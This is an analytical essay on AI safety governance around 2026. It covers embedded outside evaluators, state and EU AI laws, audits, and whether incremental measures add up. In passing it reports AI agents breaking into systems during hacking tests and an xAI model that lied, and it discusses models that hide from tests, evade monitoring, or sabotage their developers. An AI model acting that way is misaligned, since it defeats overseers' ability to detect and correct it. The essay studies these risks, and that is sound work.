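The other two agreements at OpenAI are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, the company's largest so far, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on further negotiation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says this looks more like contract work than oversight, and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own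 safety practices and commitments. Companies word those commitments loosely, so an insider's check on them could be especially useful.

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a reasonable defence of starting small. Thezvi thinks the agreements clearly break Altman's promise but is still glad they exist. The defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had called the programme a first step towards employee-like access, rather than linking it to the White House accord, which sets a lower standard.

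It is too early to judge the agreements by their results. Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo's will take longer. METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025.

The embedded evaluators named so far appear to be only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea, but this demands nothing of their companies until they let evaluators in. It is also unclear whether the pauses have ended. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest training run doesn't show that the September pause is over, since OpenAI may have done that training earlier.

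### Accidents, arguments and other pressures

The strongest evidence that the break-ins mattered is the change in what OpenAI accepted before and after them. METR (2026) disclosed at the time that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's public post. In November, OpenAI agreed that Transluce would keep editorial control of its report and could tell readers what the company had refused or removed. People had been arguing for independent evaluation for years, so it's hard to see why OpenAI would have given up that much control within five months if nothing had happened in between.

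But both companies were building on earlier work. METR ran its first embedded exercise at Anthropic in March. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, called independent evaluations critical to safety. All but one of the experts in the 2023 survey had agreed that companies should commission outside audits. When the break-ins made companies look for something to offer, they could take up a proposal that others had already worked out and tried once on a small scale, and without those years of argument they might have offered something less useful.

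If the break-ins were the main cause, we might also expect the company with the worst break-in to have changed the most. OpenAI's agents caused the most serious incident, but Anthropic made the first promise and has given METR better access. This is weak evidence, since there are only two companies and both had incidents, but it suggests that a company's existing attitude to outsiders strongly affects how it responds to an accident.

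The promises of September concerned a new kind of access, and pre-release testing by outside evaluators stayed rushed after the break-ins. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its September release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that other evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

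Other pressures were growing at the same time:

- **Law.** Proposals for independent verification were advancing in Congress and several states, so companies had reason to expect a requirement.
- **Staff.** Amodei's pledge came two months after the Hugging Face break-in but only days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology.
- **Investors.** A company that is planning to sell shares to the public wants to look well run. Investors who can't judge the quality of an assessment may be satisfied by the announcement of one, so this pressure could produce agreements without much access.

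These causes were connected. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the researcher's resignation, which then caught lawmakers' attention. On that account, the accident had part of its effect through staff and politicians, so neither the accident nor the pressure from staff deserves all the credit. But the employees' letter came out in the same month as the break-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with outside evaluators, so some change would probably have come anyway, more slowly.

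Past accidents have led industries to regulate themselves at very different speeds. The American nuclear industry created INPO within a year of Three Mile Island, while the American chemical industry took several years after Bhopal to create Responsible Care. INPO had the backing of an insurer and a regulator long after the accident had left the news. Embedded evaluators have neither, and OpenAI can decline to renew the agreements it has signed. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. By then the break-in will be at least six months old, and OpenAI may be under less pressure to agree.

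## Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Many people who support modest AI laws would prefer much stronger measures, such as an international agreement not to build superintelligent AI until someone can show it is safe. They support published safety frameworks and incident reports because they hope these will make larger measures possible later, not because they expect them to prevent a catastrophe.

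Small steps could lead to larger ones in several ways. A reporting duty gives a government trained staff and records of who can build the most advanced systems, and it would need both to restrict those systems. Companies that must publish their tests and can't punish employees who speak up will find it harder to hide alarming behaviour in their models, and an early scare might persuade politicians to act. Legislators who have passed one AI safety law may also find a second one less strange.

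The same measures could also make larger ones harder to achieve. A legislature that has just regulated AI may see no need to do so again, which is sometimes called regulation fatigue. Campaigners also have limited time, and work on a weak bill can take time away from a strong one. This tradeoff is easy to overstate, because endorsing a bill takes an afternoon and there is often no stronger bill to endorse instead. It is more serious for an organisation that drafts the weak bill and lobbies for it.

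Weak rules have often come before strong ones, but have just as easily led nowhere. Even when a strong rule followed, growing public worry may have caused both rules. Experiments can rule out that explanation, but only for decisions much simpler than passing a law.

### The foot-in-the-door effect

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had not been contacted before. Psychologists call this increase the foot-in-the-door effect.

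Later studies found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled fifteen years of research from more than 120 experimental groups. The average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found that the effect was more likely when people had carried out the first request and when the second request continued the first. If that applies to AI at all, a company that has run outside tests for a year should be more open to longer ones than a company that has only signed a pledge.

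But there are good reasons to doubt that the foot-in-the-door effect applies to companies and legislatures. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. A company has no self-image in that sense, though its staff do, and the safety team it hires for a small measure may argue for a larger one. A legislature's membership changes between votes, and the second bill attracts lobbyists who want to stop it, whereas the housewives in the experiment faced no paid opposition. Even among individuals the effect is weak, so it deserves little weight in predicting what companies and legislatures will do.

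### When a small measure replaces a larger one

The best-known evidence that small steps can instead reduce support for larger ones comes from climate policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some participants could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available.

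The researchers attributed the effect to false hope, because the nudge seemed to offer a way to deal with climate change without paying much. Telling participants how little the nudge would achieve helped to remove the effect and didn't make the nudge less popular. Supporters of incremental AI measures can therefore guard against this effect fairly easily by being frank about how small the measures are.

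These participants chose between policies on a questionnaire, all at one time, and no real tax was at stake. Legislators usually face a weak bill this year and perhaps a stronger one in three years, by which time the first may have failed publicly. Still, the result seems to apply better to legislatures than the foot-in-the-door effect does, because it concerns policies rather than favours. It also suggests that companies may be right to hope voluntary measures will persuade legislators to hold back.

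The two effects may roughly cancel out on average. Maki and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of attempts to promote one environmentally friendly behaviour. These attempts slightly raised people's intentions to do other green things, but had almost no average effect on what they did or which policies they supported.

### Climate policies that grew stricter in stages

Research on actual laws is more encouraging, though it can't prove cause and effect as an experiment can. Meckling and colleagues (2015) studied 54 countries, states and provinces with a price on carbon. Almost two thirds had first adopted policies that supported renewable energy. They argued that the early policies created companies that stood to gain from stricter rules and would lobby for them.

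In 2002, for example, California required electricity suppliers to get 20 per cent of their power from renewable sources by 2017. It then brought that date forward to 2010, and raised the target to 33 per cent by 2020, then 50 per cent by 2030, then 60 per cent by 2030. Solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same years, so each new target was less daunting than it would have been at the start. Pahle and colleagues (2018), who studied California and Germany, argued that policymakers can plan for such increases by choosing early measures that remove obstacles to later ones.

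On this account, a small measure leads to a larger one when it creates supporters or makes the next step easier. Publishing a safety framework does little toward either. Outside audits look more promising, because auditing firms gain from further audits and should learn to do them faster. However, firms that depend on developers for fees might lobby for frequent audits that are easy to pass.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Places that worry most about the climate will tend to adopt both subsidies and carbon prices, so the subsidies may not have led to the carbon prices. More than a third of the places in the study priced carbon without the earlier step. And clean energy got cheaper with use, whereas some AI safety measures may get more expensive as models improve, as the monitorability tax suggests.

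### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

People who would rather campaign for a ban also argue that extreme demands make modest ones look reasonable. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement.

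But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. This suggests that a calmly argued demand for a ban may not make audits look moderate. Nor is the finding a good reason to destroy property, because two of the same researchers found in earlier experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that carried them out.

Demands may affect political debate differently from how they affect survey participants. Schifeling and Hoffman studied American writing about climate change during the campaign to make universities sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The campaign's demand gained limited support, but milder ideas such as a carbon tax got more attention and became more respectable. Other events in the same years could also have caused this shift. Still, public debate is closer than a survey to how legislators and executives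 encounter AI policy.

None of this research settles the question for AI, so the AI laws themselves may be better evidence.

### How company practice became law

California tried a larger step first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, a more limited bill that became law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 53 left out the audits, though Wiener predicted that they could return under the next governor.

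Voluntary practice clearly shaped SB 53. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators noted that publishing frameworks was already "an industry best practice" among the major developers, but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently. They therefore made the practice compulsory for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can even meet the transparency report requirement by putting the necessary information in its system card.

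The law also added several things that companies had not been doing reliably or at all:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.
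- A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- Companies can't retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

The whistleblower rules are stronger than they look because once an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But they cover only staff who work on safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

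The incident rules are narrower. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

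This weakens the hope that modest laws will reveal warning signs. The public learned of the break-ins from the companies involved. Officials may learn a lot from incident reports to California, but voters will see much less, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and its first summary of them, due by January 2027, will be anonymised.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter also builds on company frameworks and model reports, but developers send the full documents to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary. The chapter calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

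A bill can also be weakened before it becomes law, as New York's RAISE Act was. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and made the act similar to SB 53.

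Illinois used the same model for SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The act's definition of catastrophic risk begins with the same words as California's, and its main addition is a yearly audit.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
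| Publication | Framework and a report with each model | Summaries where necessary | Framework and a report with each model | As in California, plus a summary of each audit |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | No retaliation; yearly notice to staff | No separate rules; general labour law applies | Internal reporting duties beyond California's |
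| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of third parties | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | Yearly compliance audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's fines are far larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. But the EU can impose these fines only for breaches of the AI Act, and a company can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way.

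### Enforcement up to December 2026

There is very little enforcement to judge. The New York and Illinois duties had not started by December 2026, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months.

In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens can't sue over a missing framework, though employees can sue over retaliation. In early 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building his office's AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His best-known AI inquiry at the time concerned sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, a matter SB 53 doesn't cover.

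California's November suit against OpenAI is much closer to the law's subject. But the case is only weeks old, so we can learn little from it about how a court would treat a developer that broke its own framework.

### The move towards audits

The Illinois audit is the clearest case of a later law requiring more than an earlier one. Each large developer must hire an independent third party for the audit every year, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a change from transparency to verification.

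The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the job. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary. These details come from *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a Californian bill on the same subject.

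This kind of audit checks compliance and doesn't establish that a model is safe. As with certification in the chemical industry, a company could pass without doing much to reduce risk.

California has been slower to require audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, early versions of SB 53, a bill on bias in medical AI, and two bills on companion chatbots all required yearly audits, but the requirements were dropped from all four. Business groups had argued that hardly anyone was qualified to conduct the audits and that no standards existed for them.

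The state responded by trying to create the profession first. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which anyone selling the audits the law covers must be registered. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers can pay these organisations a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

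Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. An audit may still benefit a developer, because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from the developer's model.

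Both bills also became weaker as they were amended. In June, SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. In the final version, the organisations propose their own methods and the agency decides whether they qualify. The starting date of AB 1405 moved from 2027 to 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

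Even so, these laws fit the pattern in climate policy better than anything else in AI. They should make a later mandate cheaper and remove the objection that there is nobody to carry it out. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the legal news service MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". MLex reports that Virginia and Connecticut have also begun preparatory work. But the Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, so the first auditors may have to work out standards as they go.

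### Does the law fix a weak standard in place?

Critics object that these laws take whatever companies have written and make it official. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that an auditor adds little if the company wrote the rules to be easy to follow. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it could address all ten without promising anything difficult.

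Anthropic's response to SB 53 supports the objection. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. According to Gallagher, the new framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary.

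Companies used to be able to break their safety promises without penalty. A week after xAI published its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in August 2025, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and explained that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Under SB 53, the attorney general could take a case like this to court, where xAI would have to defend that reading. The law also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework.

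Both arguments can be right. A fine for breaking a promise gives companies a reason to keep their existing promises, and also a reason to make vaguer ones. xAI dropped its numerical limit five months after SB 53 took effect. We can't tell whether the law was the reason, but a company worried about fines would have done the same. The duty to justify changes hasn't stopped developers from loosening their frameworks, and Zhu found that they were no more open about changes after the law took effect.

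Vague wording can protect a company even when it has retained a fairly specific rule. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as "High" in cybersecurity but did not clearly apply the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. An auditor could at least have given a formal opinion on which reading was right.

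Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion. For someone with savings of $100,000, a fine in the same proportion would be about 14 cents. Publicity, legal costs and the possibility of several violations would make a real case more serious than that, but the fine alone is unlikely to delay a profitable release.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thinks SB 53 may be better for not setting minimum requirements, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees and suggests borrowing from accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, so that neither politicians nor the audited companies set the standard. California's original plan for a commission was closer to this than the law it passed.

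### Is this escalation?

On paper, the demands on developers have clearly grown. In 2023 developers made voluntary promises. By 2026 they faced publication and incident-reporting requirements in California and the prospect of mandatory audits in Illinois. It is harder to show that the early steps caused the later ones.

The best evidence that small steps led to larger ones is that later measures copied earlier ones. California's legislators cited voluntary frameworks when they made frameworks compulsory, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws. Illinois could concentrate on what to add because it started from a text that developers were already subject to. The earlier laws therefore seem at least to have made the later one easier to write,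 and probably easier to pass.

The companies' positions changed as well. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to work out a testing regime gradually before anyone settled on legal standards. By June 2026 its chief executive was calling for mandatory outside testing that could block releases. OpenAI had concerns about SB 53 in 2025 but backed the Illinois audits a year later. Living under a mild law may have reassured OpenAI. Or both companies may have become more worried about their own models, or expected stricter laws anyway and wanted them to bind their rivals too.

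Public concern could explain much of the trend even if the small steps had no effect. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere can't explain the Illinois law, because the legislature passed SB 315 in May, before they happened. They may have increased support for California's SB 813, which the state senate first passed by 31 to 7 and then approved in its final version by 37 to 0 on 30 August. But by then the bill had lost its commission and its standards, which would also have made it easier to support.

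The legislation didn't get steadily stronger either. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were both stronger than the laws that replaced them. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had an audit requirement before Illinois passed one. Defenders of small steps can answer that he didn't sign it, and that SB 53 became law after the stronger bill had failed. This is a fair point about what was achievable in 2025, but it doesn't show that SB 53 brought audits any closer in California, where they are still voluntary.

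The laws themselves provide for limited escalation. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that a state department would recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Under the statute, those recommendations concern only who and what the law covers, such as the definition of a frontier model, and needn't address whether the duties are strong enough.

A small step can also prevent larger ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require transparency and third-party audits nationwide, but would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the same areas. OpenAI and Anthropic want federal standards, and OpenAI says consistent rules would be better for security and for the quality of assessors. The bill had not advanced by September, according to MLex. If it passed, developers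 in every state would face audits, which is more than California now requires. But a state that later found those audits too weak might no longer be able to require better ones, and campaigners would then have to persuade Congress instead.

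## Why are incremental proposals often judged too optimistic?

People call incremental proposals too optimistic for different reasons. Some doubt that companies will carry out even cheap measures. Some expect the measures to achieve too little, or think one careless company could cause a disaster however well the rest behave. Others fear that modest measures mainly help companies look responsible. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others, and a good reply to one may not answer another.

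### Will companies carry out even cheap measures?

Companies have neglected or mishandled some measures that require almost no resources. By June 2026, only two of nine graded companies had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic employs many people who worry about catastrophic risk, yet it repeatedly and accidentally exposed models' reasoning to its graders. A company with fewer such people would presumably do worse.

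In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris imagined an AI company whose leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of advanced AI but don't take seriously the possibility that their own models will work against them. Ten employees do take it seriously. Like many start-ups, the company lets staff start projects without much permission, but the ten have little influence over anyone else. They can only try to make letting them carry on easier for the company than firing them.

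Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The measures must also place very little burden on colleagues, because the company will undo anything that makes other people's work harder. The ten can do complicated work within their own team, but whatever they ask of other teams has to be very simple. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially under these conditions.

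Several commenters found even this too hopeful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. A change to a complicated system may break something, and even asking another team for information takes up its time. He said one likely exception was checking the company's own use of its models after the fact. Another participant thought he was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

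Shah also thought 3 per cent was too high a figure for the safety team's share of computing power. Ten people are 1 per cent of the staff in a company with 1,000 researchers, but one commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to choose a higher figure because some of the team's projects would be useful to the company for other reasons. Shah guessed 0.3 per cent, because he expected a safety team to need less computing power per person than the people who build more capable models, and an indifferent company to value its work less. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 3 per cent is $300 million and 0.3 per cent is $30 million. But Shah thought a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent, so the burden on colleagues seems the more serious obstacle.

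Commenters suggested other ways the ten could fail. The company might keep its teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about misaligned AI because it sees them as troublemakers. If AI takes over most of the research, a few trusted staff might do the important work in secret. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. The two sides disagree about the reason, so the dismissals are ambiguous evidence here, but they show that prominent safety staff can't count on keeping their jobs.

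The objection is strongest against measures that need colleagues' cooperation inside a careless company. It is weaker when outsiders can see whether the company has acted, as with a system card, or when the law requires the measure. Some safeguards, such as those that stop customers from tricking the model into misbehaving, also improve the product the company sells. People outside the company can do much of the research in advance, so that the ten inside only have to put the results into practice. Shlegeris recommended planning for this.

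He has since come somewhat closer to his critics' view. In his 2026 article on the tradeoff model for Redwood Research, he wrote that he was "less into this theory of change" and relatively more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He worried that taking the company's perspective had biased him towards what people can do with little influence. But he still thought it reasonably likely that a few employees using techniques that take few resources would be an important source of risk reduction. One reader of the article was less sure, because models are getting better at hacking and might learn to defeat such safeguards even if they work today.

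### How much do small reductions add up to?

Suppose the companies do carry out the measures. If five independent measures each remove 10 per cent of the risk that remains, the share left is

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent. If the five measures fail together, about 90 per cent is left.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely routes to a catastrophe, and each of five safety measures would block 100 of them on its own. If the measures are independent, each one blocks a tenth of the routes still open, so the second blocks 90 and about 590 remain open after all five. But if all five block the same 100 routes, 900 remain open.

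If each measure removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a company would need 22 independent measures to cut the risk to a tenth of its original level. The seven measures that recur in expert surveys and lists would leave 48 per cent of the risk if they were independent, but they probably aren't. Risk assessments, outside testing, safety frameworks and published results all depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could get past all four. Whistleblower protection and security for model weights don't depend on these tests, so adding them should help more than adding another kind of test.

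In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether seven techniques for making models behave well might fail under the same conditions. They considered seven such conditions, including a sudden jump in capability and a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The techniques that are easy to add to current training methods shared almost all of these weaknesses, while those that are harder to add mostly avoided them. One reason is that the easy-to-add techniques all rely on a person or an AI model to judge answers, so they fail together if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

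This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. It also concerns training techniques, not company practices like audits. But practices may follow a similar pattern. Someone who chooses measures because they fit easily into what companies already do may end up with several that share a weakness.

Dung and Mai also show how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a company has ten safeguards, each of which can prevent a disaster by itself but has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10 per cent. Most incremental measures are much weaker than these safeguards. A whistleblowing policy, for example, can't prevent a disaster unless someone acts on the report.

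A good reply to the criticism that incremental proposals are too optimistic is that a company can use weak measures repeatedly. Anthropic describes a process in which it audits a model with many methods in parallel while still training it. If the audits reveal signs of misalignment, the company looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. If it keeps failing, it changes its plans. An audit that often misses a problem is still useful because the company gets several chances to notice it. This works only if the company does go back and the model hasn't learned to hide the problem from every audit.

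The 10 per cent figure could also change. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many acts by many people and institutions could together put humanity on a safer path, possibly with less extreme risks than one decisive act. For example, an outside test that removes little risk by itself could uncover something that persuades a legislature to act. How likely this is depends partly on how much warning people get.

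### Gradual or sudden progress

If AI capabilities rise gradually, dangerous models should cause limited harm before they can cause a catastrophe, and people can improve their safeguards in between. Suppose each of five successive models has an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a warning clear enough to make developers act. The chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 per cent. If capabilities jump from harmless to catastrophic with a single model, developers have only one 30 per cent chance of a warning. The same measures are therefore far more useful when progress is gradual.

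Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, have argued for years about how gradually AI will transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano holds the gradual view and predicts that world output will double within four years before it doubles within one. People would then see an enormous economic change coming. Yudkowsky doubts they would, partly because governments are slow to approve new products. He thinks an AI catastrophe could even come before self-driving cars are on general sale, because the cars need a regulator's permission. So even if progress in the laboratory is steady, the public might notice very little until late.

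The break-ins of 2026 look like the limited accidents that the gradual view predicts. They did real harm, killed nobody and probably helped bring outside evaluators into the companies. But some people inside those companies think progress has sped up. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it increasingly helped build its successors. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) quotes the employees' letter of July 2026, which warned of a real risk that development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

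The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) disagrees about the cause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that progress looks exponential only because companies keep investing more, and that the exponential trend disappears after controlling for investment. If so, progress may slow when investment slows. AI might still speed up its own development, but past growth would be weaker evidence that it will.

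Gradual progress isn't enough for safety. If models become dangerous before they become useful for controlling other models, people could watch the danger grow for years without being able to stop it. Even if they could stop it, they would still have to act on the warnings.

### The case for a halt

People who expect a sudden jump often want to halt the development of more capable AI, because a halt doesn't depend on noticing the danger in time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a halt by treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the ban harder to check, and would verify one another's compliance. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

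Other supporters address the companies directly. In *Stop!* (2026), the technology investor Geoff Ralston asks everyone building frontier AI to stop. He argues that nobody knows how to make these models reliably pursue human goals, and that people who lose control to more capable systems may never regain it. He accepts that AI could save lives, but thinks specialised models for things like biology and driving could do so without the danger. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in November that year, one congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry.

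Another argument for a halt is that it depends on fewer conditions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* examines the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which it considers the best from a frontier company. It lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to succeed. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43 per cent. The essay argues for plans that can succeed in several ways. On its reading of a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", depends on the fewest conditions.

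But a plan with few conditions can still be unlikely to work. If a halt required only an agreement between the major powers, and that agreement had a 5 per cent chance, Google's plan, at 43 per cent, would look much better. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. They offer it partly as a direction for research and policy. Its supporters can fairly reply that political will changes, and governments will need a workable text if it does.

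### What if one developer does nothing?

Suppose five developers each pose 1 unit of risk. If four of them halve their risk and the fifth does nothing, the total falls from 5 units to 3, a reduction of 40 per cent. (Adding the risks is accurate enough when each one is small.) The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Situation | Share of the original risk that remains |
|---|---|
| Four of five equally risky developers halve their risk | 60% |
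| The same four remove their risk completely | 20% |
| Four halve their risk, but the fifth was six times as risky as each of them | 80% |
| One of five equally risky developers stops altogether and the rest carry on | 80% |

The objection is therefore right that the careless company limits what the others can achieve. Even if the other four became perfectly safe, a fifth of the original risk would remain. But it goes too far in calling their efforts useless, because each company's models can go wrong separately, and making one company safer removes some of the danger. For the same reason, when a speaker in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* told safety researchers that "we're only as safe as the least safe model", the warning was useful but not literally true of accidents.

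It is closer to the truth for misuse, because a terrorist can switch to the least protected model. The other companies' safeguards then help only if that model is worse, harder to find or more expensive.

Much also depends on whether the careless company is ahead. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris suggested that if it is, its more responsible rivals should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt, even at the expense of making their own models safer. If several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless, he wrote, concerned staff at a careless company should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere.

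Will Rinehart is more optimistic. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he accepts that competition might tempt companies to skimp on testing, but argues that it has also given them powerful incentives to build better tools for aligning their models. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since a company whose model ignores instructions will lose business to one whose model follows them. But customers can't tell whether a model would sabotage its developer in rare circumstances, so competition gives a careless company much less reason to prevent that.

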